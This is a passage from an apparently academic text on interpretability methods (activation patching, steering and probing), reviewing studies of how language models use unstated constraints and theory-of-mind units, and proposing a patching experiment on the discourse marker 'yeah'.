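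Activation patching replaces the whole state. The researcher runs the model on a donor text and saves the hidden state at one token and layer. The model then processes a recipient text, and at the chosen token and layer the researcher overwrites its state with the saved one and lets the computation continue. The recipient's text and its other states at that layer stay fixed. The inserted state is one that the model produced itself, which makes it less artificial than a steered state. If the output moves towards the donor's, then some difference between the two states affects it. That difference could be the word's function, but it could also be the topic or an answer the model had already settled on. To test the probe's direction alone, the researcher can transfer only that part:

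h′ = h + ((h_donor − h) · u)u

If a full replacement has no effect, that one state doesn't carry the difference to the output by itself.

The made-up model whose state is (3, 1) for an acknowledging "yeah" and (3, −1) for an agreeing one shows how the three methods compare. Its score for "exactly" is twice the first number if the model ignores function, and twice the first number minus the second if it uses function. The steering vector is v = (0, −1).

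| Change to the acknowledging state | New state | Score if the model uses function | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 5 | 6 |
| Remove the direction of function | (3, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| Steer with α = 2 | (3, −1) | 7 | 6 |
| Steer with α = 10 | (3, −9) | 15 | 6 |
| Patch in the agreeing state | (3, −1) | 7 | 6 |

Steering with α = 10 gives a score of 15, although the model never scores "exactly" above 7 without intervention.

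### The car at the car wash

If someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many language models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* whether such models fail to represent this unstated constraint or represent it without using it. The task is closer to pragmatics than most work on patching, because the model has to infer something the speaker takes for granted.

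Each of the 100 scenarios has four versions. In the active version, the constraint applies but is unstated. The removed version changes the situation so that the constraint no longer applies, for instance because the person only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash. The explicit version is the active one plus a sentence that states the constraint. The salience control instead adds a neutral sentence of similar length in the same place, to check whether any extra sentence would have the same effect.

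The researchers then trained linear probes to tell active from removed versions, using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. They tested the probes by grouped cross-validation, dividing the scenarios into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating this until each group had served as the test. All versions of a scenario stayed in the same group, so a probe could not succeed by recognising a scenario from its training data.

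In the patching test, the researchers copied the last token's state from the explicit version of a scenario into the active or removed version of the same scenario, at the layer where the probe had been most accurate. They measured the decision as the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the tempting one.

| | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer for the probe | 27 | 20 |
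| Probe accuracy | 94.5% | 88.0% |
| Correlation between probe score and decision | 0.125 | 0.224 |
| Active version, before → after patching | 1.40 → 7.78 | 0.49 → 0.42 |
| Removed version, before → after patching | 1.66 → 0.82 | 0.05 → 0.07 |

The last two rows are in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. Adding one nat to the difference multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the tempting one by e, about 2.72. In Qwen3-14B, the patch added 6.38 nats, which multiplied the odds by about 590, from roughly 4:1 to roughly 2,400:1. In GPT-OSS-20B, it subtracted 0.07 nats, which lowered the odds by about 7%.

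Li and colleagues conclude that both models represent the constraint, but that in GPT-OSS-20B the part of the network that produces the decision doesn't use it. They call this a routing failure.

### Other explanations for the result

The probes may have detected differences in wording. The scenarios came from an earlier collection, the Heuristic Override Benchmark, which Li, Zhang and colleagues later audited in *The Model Says Walk* (2026). Only four of 100 pairs were minimal pairs, whose texts are nearly identical apart from the constraint. The two texts in a pair differed in length by 10.2 words on average. In the car-wash pair, one person wants a clean car "before a road trip tomorrow" and the other needs a gift card for a friend's birthday. If the probed pairs were like these, a probe could have learned that versions with the constraint removed tend to be longer or to involve collecting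 something small. Grouped cross-validation doesn't prevent this, because these patterns can recur across scenarios.

The probe's accuracy at each layer also fits this explanation, at least for GPT-OSS-20B. It reached 87.5% by layer 4 and then stayed between 86% and 88% up to the last layer. The model could hardly have inferred the practical consequences of each situation that early, whereas cues from individual words are available almost at once. In Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose more slowly, from 81.5% at layer 4 to 90% at layer 16 and 94.5% at layer 27, which is more compatible with the probe detecting something the model had inferred. A classifier trained only on word counts and text length would show how much of the probe's accuracy on each model these features could explain.

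The patching result for GPT-OSS-20B covers a single token and layer. The probe was equally accurate at layers 7 and 20, so layer 7 would have been as reasonable a choice as layer 20. The paper mentions patching sweeps over layers and positions and a control with shuffled donors, but its appendix gives no results for any of them. The choice of position can matter a lot, since in Laubrock's exchanges between training stages, the states at the question mattered far more for authorship than those at the text.

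GPT-OSS-20B's answers also give direct evidence that the constraint affects its decisions. The model answered 94.1% of the explicit versions correctly but only 69.4% of the salience controls, so information from the added sentence must have affected the answer by some route. The model normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it may do much of the relevant work after the token that the researchers patched. It would help to know whether the explicit prompt, which served as the donor, already favoured the correct answer at that token. If it didn't, the patch had no such preference to transfer.

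*The Model Says Walk* also compared trips to a car wash with trips to a coffee shop in seven models, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. In GPT-OSS-20B, the preference for walking was on average 2.0 nats lower for the car wash, which divides the odds of walking by about seven. But the preference for walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away was 4.6 nats, so the model still recommended walking to a nearby car wash. The two kinds of question also differ in wording, so the need to take the car may not account for the whole difference. Still, the model seems to give that need too little weight rather than ignore it.

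The positive result in Qwen3-14B is stronger evidence, but the patch overwrote the entire state, so it could have transferred an answer such as "drive" along with, or instead of, the constraint. The results on the removed versions count against this, because patching in "drive" should have made the correct answer lose far more than the 0.84 nats it did. Shuffling the donors would be a further check. If a donor about moving a sofa helped just as much with the car wash, the patch would be transferring a general preference for the cautious option. Using the salience control as a donor would also help show how much of the effect comes from an extra sentence.

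Qwen3-14B already favoured the correct answer by 1.40 nats on average, so the patch wasn't mainly correcting errors either. The average doesn't show how many wrong answers became right.

*The Model Says Walk* provides better materials for repeating the experiment. In each of its 100 new pairs, the two versions differ by one small edit, such as changing "couch" to "lamp", and by at most two words in length. For every version, at least four of five human raters agreed on the right action. The paper describes probing and patching on such pairs as a natural next step.

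### Shared components for theory of mind and pragmatics

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people. According to many accounts of pragmatics, listeners rely on it, for example to recognise irony. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) investigated whether language models use the same internal components for theory of mind and pragmatics. Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68. General ability could explain this correlation, since better models tend to do better at most tasks, so the researchers also intervened on 20 of the models.

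The method comes from brain imaging. A model reads target stories that require theory of mind and control stories that don't. In one target story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. The question is where he will look for them. In a control story, an old printed bus schedule gives a departure time that has since changed. Both stories involve outdated information, but only the target story involves a belief.

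The researchers recorded every unit, meaning each single number in each layer's output, at the last token before the answer. For each unit, they calculated

t = (average for target stories − average for control stories) / standard error of the difference

They selected units that responded significantly differently to the two kinds of story, up to 1% of all units in the model, and set them to zero. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of units that responded almost identically to both kinds. They repeated this with eight ways of choosing stories and units, then tested the models on theory of mind, pragmatics, and a baseline of grammar and simple inference.

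| Effect on accuracy | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on theory of mind | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Loss on theory of mind beyond that from control units | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Loss on pragmatics | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| Loss on pragmatics beyond that from control units | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Loss on the baseline | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
| Loss on pragmatics beyond that on the baseline | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

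The estimates are regression coefficients. If they are in log-odds, as is usual for this kind of regression, the loss of 0.30 from zeroing the theory-of-mind units would lower an accuracy of 70% to about 63%, and zeroing the control units would lower it to about 65%. About three quarters of the loss in pragmatics therefore came from zeroing that many units of any kind, and less than two percentage points were specific to the theory-of-mind units. That specific effect is small, but its interval excludes zero.

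Setting units to zero may itself cause part of the general damage. For a unit whose value is normally around 50, zero is a large change. Replacing the value with its average would also remove the variation between stories, but would disturb the model less.

The study is evidence that the models use some of the same units for theory of mind and pragmatics, but only weak evidence that these units serve social reasoning in particular. Tsvilodub and colleagues predicted that the damage would be greater for pragmatics than for the baseline, but the last row of the table doesn't establish this. Zeroing the units also impaired entity tracking (keeping track of which object is where) about as much as it impaired the other two skills. The extra damage, compared with zeroing the control units, appeared mainly on stories about false beliefs and economic games, and not on stories about communicative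 intent, which seem closest to pragmatics.

None of the tasks involved identifying a marker's function, although one involved judging whether two speakers agreed. The researchers describe their method as coarse and suggest activation patching for more precise answers.

### A proposed swap of one "yeah" for another

Patching could test whether a model uses the function of "yeah" when it predicts what comes next. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have carried out the design proposed below. Wang and colleagues relied mainly on clustering, and Züfle and colleagues tested what their models' hidden states could predict.

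The closest existing experiment is in *Discursive Circuits* (Miao and Kan, 2025). They gave GPT-2 medium an opening such as "Bob is hungry", followed by "so" or "but", and two possible endings. Patching activations from the "so" version into the "but" version moved the model towards the ending that suits "so". Patching about 200 of the model's internal connections recovered about 90% of its normal preference, while patching 200 random connections recovered almost none. But they had fine-tuned the model on this task first and did not compare it with the base model. Because "so" and "but" are different words, the experiment also can't separate the effect of a word's function from that of its identity. *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) used a faster approximation of patching on short two-person dialogues with a one-token reply to locate where empathy and negotiation affect a model's output.

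For "yeah", the word would stay the same and only the earlier text would differ. Suppose Ben says "I never tried the new café" in one dialogue and "I never liked the new café" in the other. In both, Anna replies "The food there is great", and Ben answers "Yeah". In the first he can only be acknowledging what she said, while in the second he probably disagrees. Several raters should judge each "yeah" independently, and the researcher should keep only the pairs on which the raters clearly agree.

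The token right after "yeah" would be a poor measure of the effect. Patching the final-layer state at "yeah" copies the donor's entire next-token prediction, so the output would change whatever the reason for the difference. The researcher should instead end Ben's turn after "yeah" in both dialogues and measure what the model predicts Anna will say. "No, really, it is" would suit a doubtful "yeah", and "And it's cheap too" would suit an acknowledging one. The score is

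g = log P("No, really, it is") − log P("And it's cheap too")

Suppose g is −2 nats in the acknowledging dialogue and +1 in the disagreeing one. The researcher patches the state at "yeah" from the disagreeing dialogue into the acknowledging one, and g rises to −0.5. The patch has transferred 1.5 nats, half of the 3-nat difference between the dialogues. If g had been the same in both dialogues, there would have been no difference to transfer, and a null result would provide no evidence about the state at "yeah".

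A patch at the final layer can't affect Anna's turn, because no later layer takes that state as input, so the researcher has to try every earlier layer. Patching "yeah" at all layers at once would also be worthwhile. If that had no effect, the prediction would not depend on which "yeah" the model had processed. The model could still predict Anna's turn correctly by attending directly to "never liked".

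Several controls are needed to show that an effect comes from function:

- A donor with the same function, from a different dialogue, shows how much the output changes just because the state comes from somewhere else.
- A donor with the opposite function but a different topic, such as a film, shows whether the effect depends on Ben's opinion of the café. If the model represents disagreement in a general way, this donor should still work.
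- In half of the pairs, Ben should disagree by being more positive than Anna, for instance when he has always loved the café and she calls the food terrible. Otherwise the patch might transfer only a negative attitude.
- Patching the tokens just before "yeah" shows whether the relevant information is specific to that word.

The researcher would run the same new dialogues through the base model and the fine-tuned model, using ordinary speaker names instead of special tags. The comparison should also include copies of the base model fine-tuned on either ordinary prose or conversations with shuffled turns.

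The number of dialogues also affects how easily an effect can be told apart from chance. Li and colleagues worked with a typical standard deviation of about 3 nats. With 100 pairs, the standard error of the average would be 0.3 nats, so an effect of 0.5 nats could easily be chance. With 900 pairs, the standard error would be 0.1 nats, and the same effect would be clear.

| Effect of the swap in the base model | Effect in the fine-tuned model | Most likely meaning |
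|---|---|---|
| None | Clear | Fine-tuning led the model to use the function of "yeah" |
| Clear | About the same | The base model already used it |
| Clear | None | The fine-tuned model gets the information from other tokens or no longer uses it |
| None | None, though g differs between the dialogues | Both models rely on the earlier text directly |

These interpretations assume that the controls give the expected results. Even then, the first outcome could occur because fine-tuning changed the state at "yeah" or because it changed only how later layers use that state. Applying the base model's probe to the fine-tuned model would help distinguish these possibilities, as would patching the fine-tuned model's state at "yeah" into the base model, as Laubrock did with whole texts. If the patched base model predicted Anna's turn as the fine-tuned model does, the change would be mainly in the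 state itself.

Finally, the researcher could repeat the swap with only the part of the state that lies along the probe's direction. If this had nearly the same effect as the full swap, the probe would have found what the model uses. If the full swap worked and the partial one didn't, the model would be using something else in the state, no matter how accurately the probe could tell one "yeah" from the other.
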